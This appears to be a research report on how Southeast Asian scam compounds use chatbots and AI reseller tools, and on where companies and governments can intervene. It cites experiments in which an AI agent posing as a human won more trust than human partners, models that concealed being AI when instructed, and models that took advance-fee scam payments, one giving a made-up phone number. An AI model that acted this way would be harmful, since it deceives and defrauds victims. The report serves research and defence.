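# How Transnational Criminal Organizations Adopt AI Models, and Which Governance Levers Reach Them

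## Scam compounds, their protectors and the AI models within reach

A scam compound is a guarded site where many workers, some of them trafficked, commit online fraud under managers. Most known compounds are in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. The transnational criminal organizations behind them are structured groups that commit crime for profit across several countries, and many grew out of illegal gambling. China bans gambling, so from the 1990s operators ran casinos, and later gambling websites, just across the border for Chinese customers. *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), a report by an expert group convened by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), describes how the operators lost their gamblers and much of their Chinese staff when China closed its borders during the pandemic. They added online fraud and recruited workers from further and further away with advertisements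 for well-paid technology jobs.

Scam compounds have recently begun using AI models. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a study of trafficking into the compounds by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), reports that the models are used to write scripts and messages in many languages, pick out targets, make deepfakes for impersonation, and help launder the proceeds. How much these uses add depends on how the fraud already works and who allows it to continue.

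### Landlords, tenants, managers and workers

Shwe Kokko, a new town on Myanmar's border with Thailand, shows how hosting scam operations can be a property business. From 2017 a Chinese businessman, She Zhijiang, built the town through his Hong Kong company, Yatai. According to USIP, a company belonging to the Karen Border Guard Force, the local militia, gave Yatai the land, security and a concession to govern the place in practice. Fraud syndicates then moved in. A landlord in this position can earn its income from rent and services without defrauding anyone itself, and its tenants can leave. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) recounts that after Myanmar's junta raided another border site, KK Park, in October 2025, a worker told The New York Times that the company there had already rented a building in a nearby town. One facility can also house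 several operations, and survivors told OHCHR that managers sold workers between them.

The largest sites are like small towns. Survivors described compounds of more than 500 acres, surrounded by armed guards and barbed wire, with supermarkets, restaurants, brothels and casinos inside. Others occupy a hotel, a gated house or a single apartment, and some crews can pack up and move within 24 hours. These smaller sites are becoming more common. In July 2026, an analyst at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) said that raided centres had moved into villas, where police find them harder to reach (Fortune, *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech*, 2026).

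Managers come from the criminal networks and divide the staff into units, with strict limits on talk between departments. Most workers were deceived about the job or the conditions before they arrived. Once inside, one Bangladeshi survivor signed an 18-month contract that required him to bring in $200,000 in profit. A Thai survivor had a target of $9,500 a day and faced fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound for missing it. Deductions and invented debts used up the wages, and some workers had to pay $3,000 or more to leave.

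Other workers knew the job was fraud when they came, though most of them did not expect locked gates and torture. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* notes that people shift between willing and forced labour, which makes them hard to classify after a raid. One survivor told OHCHR that a former colleague, homeless after his release, thought of going back because the compound at least fed him. International law puts less weight on the distinction than police often do. Under the UN's trafficking protocol, a worker's consent is irrelevant if the recruiter used deception or force. OHCHR's interviews with 19 survivors are strong evidence about conditions, but they are weak evidence about the share of workers who were forced or deceived, because people who suffered most are more likely to be in the sample.

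### From first message to lost money

Romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, is a fraud in which the scammer builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Bruno (2026), in *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia’s Special Economic Zones*, treats it as the compounds' characteristic scam. Researchers have since interviewed 145 insiders about how the work is divided. In outline, the work has three stages.

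The scam begins with a text that seems meant for someone else, or a match on a dating app. Most recipients ignore it. For the few who answer, the next several weeks take up most of the scam. The new friend writes every day, asks about work and family, sends photographs and casually mentions some success with cryptocurrency, then offers to help the victim invest. The fraudsters run the trading site and can display whatever gains they choose. The victim puts in a little, sees it grow, and then puts in savings. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudsters demand taxes or fees, and when the victim stops paying, the friend disappears. By then the money has usually moved through intermediaries' bank accounts into cryptocurrency, on to brokers who trade privately, and back into ordinary banks.

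The last stage works without the romance. Gil's *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* describes an Australian couple, the Sawyers, who clicked on an advertisement for a cautious pension investment and lost over $2.5 million. Both had master's degrees and stock market experience. The man who dealt with them had a British accent and knew the financial vocabulary. Gil reports no use of AI in their case, and a well-rehearsed person was evidently enough to deceive them.

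A text model fits most easily into the contact and friendship stages, which consist almost entirely of typing. In *AI may replace people in Southeast Asia's scam complexes* (Ang, 2025), the researcher Ling Li said that AI already writes and sends the opening messages in some centres, and that she expects it to take over later steps. That would weaken one motive for trafficking, since compounds have recruited abroad partly to get native speakers who could defraud their compatriots. Stephanie Baroud, an Interpol analyst, doubted in the same article that trafficking would end, because the networks would find other uses for the people they move. Li worried that governments that press for raids to free their own citizens might lose interest once the captives are gone.

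### What toleration means in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos

A state-tolerated operation is one that officials, or an armed group controlling the territory, protect, tax or ignore without running it. In a state-run operation, officials would choose the targets, employ the staff and collect the proceeds as a matter of policy. The evidence from the three countries points to toleration. Survivors told OHCHR that they saw police enter compounds and take payments from managers, and that operators knew of raids in advance and moved or hid their workers. Part of this testimony is hearsay, and managers have a motive to tell captives that the police are on the payroll because it discourages complaints. Written evidence is rarer. Gil reports that investigators found a guest logbook from the entertainment rooms of a raided centre in Manila that listed politicians, municipal officials and police officers.

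In Cambodia the protectors are mostly owners with political connections. Fraud groups took over casinos and hotels that the pandemic had emptied, and USIP found that members of the local elite owned many of the buildings. The United States sanctioned the businessman Ly Yong Phat over scam compounds in September 2024, and a year later it indicted Chen Zhi, who headed the Prince Group conglomerate. Sanctions and indictments are formal accusations that do not require a trial. The claim that a large share of the profits reaches the ruling elite is weaker still, since USIP presents it only as reported. The public record shows that the government denied the problem, rejected UN findings in 2023, jailed an activist who had helped to free workers, and shut down a media outlet. In February 2025 it created a commission against online scams, and after the American indictment it arrested Chen and deported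 him. A government that profits from an industry through its friends has much more reason to shelter the industry than to shelter any one operator who has become a liability.

In 2006 Myanmar's army offered to let ethnic militias on the country's borders run self-administered zones, where any illicit business could operate, if they joined its command as border guard forces. The elected government moved against the Karen State centres in 2020 and had Shwe Kokko closed by December. The coup of February 2021 immediately reversed this. USIP holds that the generals shielded the centres to protect profits that the army was siphoning off. The bargain and the reversal are well documented, but the sums that reached the generals are inferred.

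The army mainly wants the militias' loyalty in the civil war, and the money helps to buy it. In 2023 China pressed the junta to close the compounds in Kokang, on the Chinese border, but the junta did nothing until rebel forces were driving its army out of the area. It then arrested the militia leaders there and handed six of them to China. In Karen State the militia has since renamed itself the Karen National Army. USIP thinks the change was probably meant to protect the business and distance Myanmar's army from it. The United States sanctioned the militia as a transnational criminal organization in 2025.

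The Lao government has granted the Chinese businessman Zhao Wei a concession to run the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, on the Mekong. Bruno describes the zone as a semi-autonomous enclave with its own security force, currency circulation and border controls. The US Treasury has sanctioned Zhao's network since 2018. Laos gave him a national development award in 2024, which suggests that its leaders prefer to see the zone as investment in a poor border province. They allegedly also take a cut. Lao authorities have taken limited action in the zone. They removed 6,364 people from it between September 2022 and December 2024, and formally recognised 25 of them as trafficking victims.

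These differences determine whom outsiders have to pressure. Cambodia's government can close a compound if it wants to. To do the same, Myanmar's junta would have to confront a militia it needs, and the Lao government would have to police a zone whose daily administration it has signed away.

### Counting workers and losses

The best-known estimate of scam revenue, $63.9 billion for 2023, comes from USIP, which assumed that 500,000 workers each brought in $350 a day, following a method that UNODC had used for Cambodia. USIP based the headcount on Chinese sources that put the region's online gambling workforce above one million before the pandemic, and assumed that at least half had moved into fraud. It then assigned 100,000 workers to Cambodia, 120,000 to Myanmar, 85,000 to Laos, smaller numbers elsewhere, and the remainder to "other countries". Any error in the headcount or the $350 changes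 the total proportionally. It also affects the claim that fraud earns Cambodia the equivalent of half its formal GDP, which uses the same calculation for 100,000 workers. USIP's headline figure for the Mekong countries, $43.8 billion, does not match its own rows for Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, which add up to $39.0 billion.

Published counts of scam-compound workers repeat one another, so their agreement is poor confirmation. In 2023 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) cited sources according to which at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held and forced to commit fraud. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* repeats those figures, and USIP used the same two numbers for all scammers in each country, willing or not. OHCHR's 2026 report then gave a workforce of at least 300,000 from 66 countries, with USIP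 among its sources. USIP's own figures for the three Mekong countries total 305,000. Stimson Center cites OHCHR's figure as the number of people trafficked, although OHCHR gave it as the size of the workforce. Several hundred thousand workers is a reasonable order of magnitude, but nobody has a sound count of how many are captives.

UNODC (2024) estimated that people in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to fraud in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion, but Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, notes that this one also covers Australia and New Zealand, so some of the increase may come from the wider area covered. Both ranges measure what people in those places lost, while USIP's total measures what compound workers took, wherever the victims lived.

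The range of estimates is wider for the United States. Consumers reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses for 2024 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the agency estimates that the true cost may have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Nearly all of the difference is an adjustment for unreported fraud. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* explains that the adjustment rests on the belief that only 2 to 6.7 percent of victims report. Dividing $12.5 billion by 6.7 percent gives $187 billion, close to the FTC's figure, while dividing by 2 percent gives $625 billion. This calculation assumes that someone who lost $200,000 is as unlikely to report it as someone who lost $50. If people with large losses report more often, the true total is much lower, because large losses make up so much of the reported money.

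The FTC's estimate for people aged 60 and over ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion depending on such choices, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The $195.9 billion is best read as a ceiling. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates $119 billion for 2024, about seven times the $16.6 billion that Americans reported to the FBI.

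Most of the money in these totals has no known link to a compound. The totals also cover online shopping fraud, impostors and other scams from anywhere in the world. The US Treasury estimates that Americans lost more than $10 billion to Southeast Asian operations in 2024. There is less data on AI-enabled fraud, which the Consumer Federation of America first measured for 2025. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts the losses at $6.3 billion. That figure is probably too low, because victims can rarely tell whether a person or a model wrote to them.

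### Closed models, open-weight models and the ways in

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with software that uses them to produce text, speech or images. Whoever holds the file can control its use. A closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, runs only on its provider's servers. The provider can therefore apply safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in and out, checking identities, watching for suspicious patterns and banning accounts. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer may have trained it to refuse some requests, but users can alter their own copies, and the developer cannot see their conversations or switch the model off. Running an open-weight model requires owned or rented hardware and somebody who can operate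 it.

People reach a closed model mainly through a chatbot account or an API. With a chatbot account, a person types into a website or an app, and the provider sees that person's conversations. An API lets other software call the model, usually for a fee per unit of text. One API customer may be a firm with thousands of users of its own, such as a reseller that builds other companies' models into its product and sells access. The provider then sees a single stream of requests under the firm's name and often doesn't know who typed them. Banning a chatbot account takes a tool away from one worker or one desk, while cutting off a reseller's API access can affect every customer of its product at once, unless the reseller has a second model ready.

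### Where companies and governments can act

Outsiders can act against the compounds at seven points across supply, money and territory. At some of these points, companies far from the compounds make the decision, and they need no permission from a Cambodian landlord or a Karen colonel. But a raid or an arrest at a compound usually requires the protector's consent or defeat.

- Model: the provider of a closed model can refuse requests and ban accounts. For an open-weight model the chance to act comes mostly before release.
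- Reseller: the seller can check who its customers are, and the model's provider can cut off the seller.
- Marketplace: guarantee marketplaces, mostly on the messaging service Telegram, hold buyers' money in escrow and connect fraud operators with launderers and tool sellers. Telegram can close them, and police can seize channels. A US task force, the Scam Center Strike Force, has already taken over one Telegram channel that advertised fake jobs in Cambodian compounds.
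- Payment: banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and the issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency, can block or freeze transfers. Jacob Sims, a specialist on the region's crime, told Ang that banks have a plain interest in doing so, because each fraud takes money off their books, whereas social media companies gain traffic from the same activity.
- Connection: electricity and internet suppliers can cut off a site, and platforms can close the accounts through which it reaches victims. Meta banned over 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025.
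- Site: police or soldiers can raid a compound, free its workers and seize its phones and computers, and the landlord can evict it.
- Person: governments can arrest, extradite or prosecute managers and owners, or designate them, which means listing them under sanctions that freeze their assets and bar others from dealing with them. Evidence is the usual obstacle. When police first raided the Manila site with the logbook, they had about 36 hours to file charges, and the operations director of the Philippine anti-organised crime commission told Gil that nobody can prove a cybercrime in that time.

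## How compound workers use chatbots: 145 insider interviews and a seven-day experiment

The fullest evidence on AI use inside the compounds comes from people who worked in them. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 of these insiders between 2022 and 2025. They then ran an experiment to find out whether volunteers would come to trust a language model posing as a person, and tested whether commercial models' safeguards would have interfered. The insiders described workers who used ChatGPT every day but still handled each conversation themselves. None reported a model conducting a whole friendship alone, as the model did in the experiment.

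### Who the researchers spoke to

Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 were senior people such as team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists, who could describe parts of the business that most survivors never saw. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two researchers separately sorted a shared set of interviews into themes and mostly agreed, which gives some protection against wishful reading but not against a skewed sample. People who got out with a charity's help are probably over-represented, as they are among the survivors OHCHR interviewed. Ling Li, a co-author, is the researcher Ang quoted on the coming automation of the compounds, so her remarks there and this paper are not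 independent.

Gressel and colleagues worked out who did what in one Myanmar division of about 300 people, using floor plans sketched by trafficked workers and staffing figures confirmed by personnel staff. About 87 percent of the division, some 260 people, made first contact with victims and kept up the friendships. The other 40 or so managed the operation, extracted the money, laundered it and ran the technology. The researchers apply the 87 percent figure to scam labour in general, but one division is weak evidence for that. The split between roles is better supported, because 127 of the 145 insiders described a fixed point at which workers hand a victim over to someone more senior.

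Up to that point the work is scripted. A Malaysian survivor recalled being given dialogues to copy and paste and being trained to give the target "emotional value". Another survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, which her team had chosen because most men would not ask about the details. In the first few conversations, workers had to find out the target's job, family situation, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decided whether the person was worth more time. The scripting makes this work even easier to hand to a language model, because much of it is repetitive and managers have already written down what a good conversation looks like.

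### What ChatGPT does in a working day

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily. Thirty of them reached it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Their bosses, fearing surveillance by the Chinese government, told them not to use Chinese models. The fear is reasonable, since China has had many operators arrested, but the rule sends the compounds' drafts and translations to an American company that can also monitor its users.

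The researchers found the 34 through charities and survivor networks, which seem unlikely to favor ChatGPT users, so the finding that ChatGPT use had become ordinary by 2025 is probably right. A unanimous answer from a random sample of 34 would imply that at least nine in ten compound workers use ChatGPT, but this sample was not random.

The researchers call a practice routine if at least 75 percent of the 34 reported it. Three uses of text models were routine. Workers translate messages, so they can now write to victims in languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. They polish rough drafts into a chosen style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They also paste in a victim's latest messages, sometimes the entire chat, and ask for a fitting reply. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could vary the emotional tone. Brief video calls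 with a face swap, which replaces the worker's face with the persona's, were also routine.

Fewer than 35 percent of the 34 (at most 11 people) reported pilots that went further. In some, a model wrote many variations of the "wrong number" greeting, and people took over when a target replied. Managers also shared collections of instructions that had worked well, and a few sites tried having one worker use model-drafted replies to answer several victims at once.

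Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes the experience of Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan. He says that recruiters promised him a customer service job in Bangkok and that abductors took him from the airport to KK Park, on the Myanmar side of the border. He spent four months there in a room with hundreds of other forced workers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT. Posing as a wealthy investor, he had to keep at least ten American estate agents in conversation and get two a day to deposit money. Workers who missed their targets were beaten and given electric shocks.

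Okindo's bosses gave him a day-by-day script for one week, setting out when to discuss properties and when to bring up cryptocurrency. He used ChatGPT for what the script didn't cover. It gave him the local expressions he needed to pass as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer, and when an agent asked about a local housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and sent back the answer. Before chatbots, a compound needed somebody fluent or knowledgeable to handle such exchanges. Reuters could not verify his full account, but the outline matches what about a dozen other forced workers told the agency. HAART Kenya, an anti-trafficking group, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds in 2025.

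A Burmese man whom Reuters also interviewed had worked on romance scams since 2022. He said ChatGPT let him court dozens of targets at once, with poems and flirtatious messages that made them trust him more. His claim about trust is plausible, but his claim about numbers is weaker, because Gressel and colleagues describe dozens of simultaneous conversations per worker as normal in human-run scams. None of these witnesses could measure how much extra money the chatbot brought in.

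In June 2025, Mohammad Muzahir, an Indian man being held in a compound in the Golden Triangle in Laos, emailed the WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg under the name Red Bull. Over the following months he sent out what he could copy. According to Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*, this included dozens of scam guides and scripts, photographs, and enough information about his bosses for Greenberg to draw an organisation chart. The largest item was 100 minutes of screen recordings of the compound's WhatsApp groups, which WIRED turned into 4,000 pages of messages between workers and managers.

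Okindo told his story from memory after his release, without documents. Muzahir leaked records that managers and workers had written for one another, though he chose which ones to copy. Okindo is the more useful source on what a worker types into a chatbot, but the leak is much stronger evidence about scripts and supervision, and it supports the routine that Okindo and the 145 insiders recalled.

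OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) also confirms this use, describing a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found in *Deceptive by Design* (2026) that companies were building ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software made for scam operations, so some operators no longer need to copy and paste.

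### Assistance and full automation

In all the routine uses, the model assists a worker, who reads the victim's message, asks for a translation or a draft, and decides what to send. In full automation, software would answer the victim, remember what they had said, and keep the friendship going for weeks without anyone reading the messages. The pilots in which one worker supervises several model-drafted chats fall somewhere in between.

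The difference between assistance and full automation matters greatly to the people held in the compounds. With a chatbot's help, a manager can make a Kenyan or Vietnamese captive scam Americans or Italians. This widens the pool of people the compound can recruit, but only full automation would remove the need for hundreds of people at keyboards. Gressel and colleagues heard of automated first contact and saw automation beginning to spread into the early days of the friendship, but no insider reported a model that ran the whole friendship. The main obstacle insiders named was cost, since captive labour was still cheaper than API use.

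Even the insiders who expected more automation did not expect it to reach the final stage, when the victim invests. That stage is short, and a mistake there wastes weeks of work. The person in charge has to notice hesitation and respond at once, while also running the fake trading site, inventing transactions and moving the money on. Two other reasons seem likely, though they are inferences. Senior specialists are a small part of the 13 percent, so replacing them would save little. Managers also keep ordinary workers away from this stage, and are unlikely to want details of it on a foreign AI company's servers. One worker told the researchers that he passed each victim's account to another team once the relationship was stable, and never learned how they took the money.

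*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of criminals' online forums, contrasts a scenario of nearly autonomous "crime-gang-in-a-box" systems with one in which criminals adopt AI piecemeal and keep the same organisation and business model. It warns that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals adopt, because ready-made scripts are cheap and already fit the business. The compounds of 2024 and 2025 look like the piecemeal scenario, but they are better placed than most forum users to move beyond it because they have software teams, AI specialists and a large wage and security bill to cut.

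Gressel and colleagues call full automation inevitable because they expect API prices to keep falling, raids to make large workforces a liability, and syndicates to copy any rival that succeeds. These are good reasons to expect more automation, but nobody had seen full automation at the time of the interviews.

### A week with one human and one AI partner

The experiment tested whether a model could handle the friendship stage alone. The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks and used four for a pilot. Ten of the other 32 withdrew, leaving 22 people (14 women and 8 men) from 12 countries, most with a bachelor's or master's degree. They believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online and that both of their chat partners were human. Each participant exchanged text-only messages with both partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending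 at least 15 minutes a day with each.

One partner was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. Participants would have recognized a chatbot that replied instantly and never wrote first, so the researchers built software around the models to time replies, manage memory and start conversations. Both partners followed a seven-day plan that drew on real scam playbooks, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic and banned links, pictures and calls. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

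At the end, participants filled in standard questionnaires about their trust in each partner. The AI scored higher on the combined measure (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about seven times in a thousand if the partners were equal). The gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The AI's lead on reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise, could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Participants sent the AI between 70 and 80 percent of their messages, and one called the conversations "almost addictive".

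The paper reports that 46 percent installed the AI's app and 18 percent the human's. With 22 participants, that is 10 people against 4.

Some participants had doubts. One asked whether the partner was using AI, and believed the partner's reply that he was typing between work projects. The AI once forgot a participant's name, but the participant accepted its apology. Yet when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, where guessing would have produced about 11. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It is equally possible that the signs were visible all week and that participants, expecting two humans, had no reason to look for them. The experiment's design cannot distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, a timely warning would protect people far better than the results suggest.

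### How much weight the result can bear

The human side is the weakest part of the comparison. The human partners came from the same university, had six hours of training over two days, and took part as one of their regular work duties. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers, with months of practice and under threat of violence, would probably do better. The experiment therefore shows that the model outdid novices. Part of its lead may also come from attention, since software can always answer and a university employee has other things to do. A fraudster would value that advantage too, but a compound worker under quota also gives victims a great deal of attention.

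The installation result is less reliable than the trust scores because the two requests were different. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, each with its own pretext. The AI's persona had prepared for the request on day five by mentioning helping a friend improve the app. A participant who would have installed a useful tool but not a game, whoever asked, would make the AI look more persuasive.

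The numbers are also small. Everyone received both requests, so the comparison depends on people who installed only one of the apps, but the paper gives only the totals, ten installs for the AI and four for the human. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the other six installed only the AI's, and chance would produce a split this uneven about 3 times in 100. If nobody installed both, the split is ten to four, which chance would produce about 18 times in 100. The difference passes the usual threshold of 5 in 100 only under the first assumption, although the researchers call it significant.

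The setting helped both partners. They introduced themselves as part of the study team, so their request to install an app had a university behind it. Installing an app is a different decision from sending savings to a stranger's trading site, and the researchers say the 46 percent does not predict financial losses. Most real attempts end because the target stops answering, a problem that the rule of 15 minutes a day removed. Seven days is also short for a fraud that can take months. Ten participants, almost a third of those enrolled, withdrew. They may have been the people who found the chats tedious, though nothing indicates which partner their absence would favour.

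There is reason to expect stronger effects in real scams, because compounds select their targets for loneliness and responsiveness, and the experiment did not. Gressel and colleagues give a weaker reason, that the educated and digitally experienced people in their sample should be harder to fool than typical victims. This is only partly convincing, since the Sawyers, the Australian couple in Gil's account, were also well educated.

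The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a commercial model from early 2025, with some software around it, could keep up a believable friendship for a week with people who expected a human. That may be enough for much of the friendship stage, where the aim is only to build enough trust for a handover.

### Whether a model admits to being one

The researchers also tested whether models would say they were AIs when sincerely asked, a safeguard that ought to defeat this kind of deception. They gave the scam persona to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked each model five plain questions, 20 times per question. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 trials. The persona included an instruction to hide this, so the test measured how the models behaved under that instruction, not their default behaviour. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers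 have since released several generations.

In later tests, newer models disclosed that they were AI more often by default, but an instruction could still suppress this. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, used questions that about 750 people in 49 countries had written or spoken when asked how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. When given a role to play but no instruction to conceal anything, GPT-4o disclosed in 13 percent of replies to direct questions and the newer GPT-5.1 in 86 percent. When the institute added one sentence forbidding disclosure to the instructions of the models that disclosed most, their rates fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from almost 90 percent to below 5. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same institute, found the same pattern in both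 text and voice.

Assigning a chatbot a professional role can, on its own, make it much less likely to disclose that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), sixteen open-weight models with neutral instructions acknowledged being AI in more than 99 percent of replies to questions about their expertise. When given professional personas, they did so in 36.2 percent of replies on average. With the financial adviser persona, the closest to what a compound needs, the rate was 35.4 percent on the first question.

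Disclosure also depends on someone asking whether they are talking to an AI, and only 31 percent of the queries in *RealityTest* asked directly. People in dating scenarios were less likely to ask directly, probably because they risked offending a real match. Even a model that always answered truthfully would therefore leave many romance-baiting victims uninformed.

### Refusals

A model can also refuse to take part, and the newest evidence on this is from November 2026. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested ten current models at the security company F-Secure. Each model played a seller who offers free garden furniture and collects a delivery fee in advance, a common scam on marketplace sites. The instructions were ordinary and did not use the word "scam". The simulated buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations.

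xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused but usually let the buyer pay on delivery, which protected the buyer just as well. It took an advance payment in 25 of 120 conversations, and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro did so in 90. Buyers who demanded proof of a traceable person did best, but the open-weight Kimi K3 gave some of them an invented phone number, and all 16 who received one paid. In 133 conversations, a model took the payment even though its written reasoning had identified the exchange as a possible scam.

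The buyers in this test were copies of the same models, and their instructions mentioned a simulation, so the payment rates are weak evidence of how human victims would behave. The test probably understates how hard it is for a model to recognize romance-baiting. The furniture seller has to ask for money, which gives the model a reason to refuse, but it has almost no reason to refuse a worker who wants a warm reply to a message about a bad day at the office.

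### Filters that read one message at a time

The same problem defeats content filters, separate programs that scan messages for harmful material. Gressel and colleagues tested three that developers can add to their products: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons, they did not send victims' real chats to outside companies, and instead had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that stopped before any request for money. Specialists in the fraud checked 40 percent of them. They did the same for two other scams and for ordinary chat. A conversation counted as flagged if any message in it set off the filter.

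| Conversations (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The 18.8 percent is misleading. The researchers read the flagged romance-baiting conversations and found that every one had been flagged for the wrong reason. In one case, the filter had marked a fond remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The filters therefore correctly identified none of the 250. Llama Guard did well on tax scams because those contain threats and demands. OpenAI's and Google's tools missed all the scams, more because they are designed to detect abuse and toxicity than because they work poorly.

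Gressel and colleagues recommended that filters follow whole conversations. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that does this, using open-weight models and a running summary of the chat. The detector flagged all 83 conversations in a public collection of real romance frauds, typically by the sixth message of chats that ran to several hundred. In a mixed set, it caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations.

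The score of 83 out of 83 should be read with caution because the collection contains only frauds, so a detector that flagged everything would score the same. The harmless conversations are a better check, but most are short everyday dialogues from research collections and do not much resemble two strangers getting to know each other online. Other work also suggests that recognising a scam is easier than tracking how it unfolds. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026), GPT-4o sorted 43 of 58 grooming messages into the right stage without seeing the rest of the chat, but its instructions already told it to look for a romance scam. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) drew 11,573 conversations from scam reports and found that language models were only moderately good at predicting a scammer's next move.

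False alarms become a bigger problem at scale. Four mistakes in 150 is a false-alarm rate of 2.7 percent. If one conversation in a thousand were a scam, a detector with that rate would raise about 27 false alarms for each fraud it caught, and many of them would wrongly identify someone's new friend as a criminal.

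## 007TG and KT: software that resells AI models to scam operators

Reseller software puts another company between the scammer and the AI model. C4ADS studied two such products, KT Smart Translation and a suite called 007TG, which it learned of through interviews with scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. It worked with the Associated Press (AP), which published its own investigation with the American television series FRONTLINE in June 2026. Because the C4ADS and AP publications come from the same inquiry, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

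The inquiry's best-documented user is Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. According to Associated Press' *US tech powers global scam industry*, he posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean, and had four days to make each target fall in love with her. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month, including a pastry chef in Turkey, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina. The AI Incident Database's *Pig-butchering scammers* identifies his software as KT and the compound as Tai Chang.

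One worker cannot have courted all 50,000 people in a month. A worker who kept 100 conversations going and finished each in four days would get through about 750. Most of the 50,000 probably received an opening message and never replied, and sending messages in bulk doesn't require a language model. The 17 countries are better evidence of what the AI added, since one worker could not have written to people in all of them in their own languages without it.

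Tai Chang stands in territory held by the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, an armed group separate from the Karen National Army, which protects KK Park. According to the Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, the United States sanctioned the group in November 2025 for supporting scam centres, and freed captives have described beatings and torture by its soldiers.

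### What KT and 007TG sell

KT is short for a Chinese name that C4ADS translates as Kongtian Intelligent Customer Acquisition. A worker logs in to social media accounts inside the program, which supports 14 platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and the Vietnamese messaging app Zalo. The program then translates conversations through Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT or the South Korean service Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages.

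The program's interface comes in about a dozen languages, including Burmese, Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic and Oromo. KT's makers present it as a tool for Chinese businesses that want to sell abroad. These languages fit the workforce of a scam compound better than that of an ordinary export business, though a Chinese exporter could conceivably employ Oromo speakers.

KT also has four chatbots that a user can open beside a conversation. One role-plays a member of a profession, retaining facts the user gives it about that profession and suggesting replies such a person might write. Workers can therefore get, within KT, the kind of help that Duncan Okindo got from ChatGPT at KK Park. A second chatbot searches the web, a third gives access to Google's Gemini, and the fourth takes bug reports. All four answer in Chinese by default, even when the user writes in another language. C4ADS concludes that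 KT expected mostly Chinese-speaking users. Given the languages of the interface, the chatbots may have been meant more for team leaders than for the foreign workers under them.

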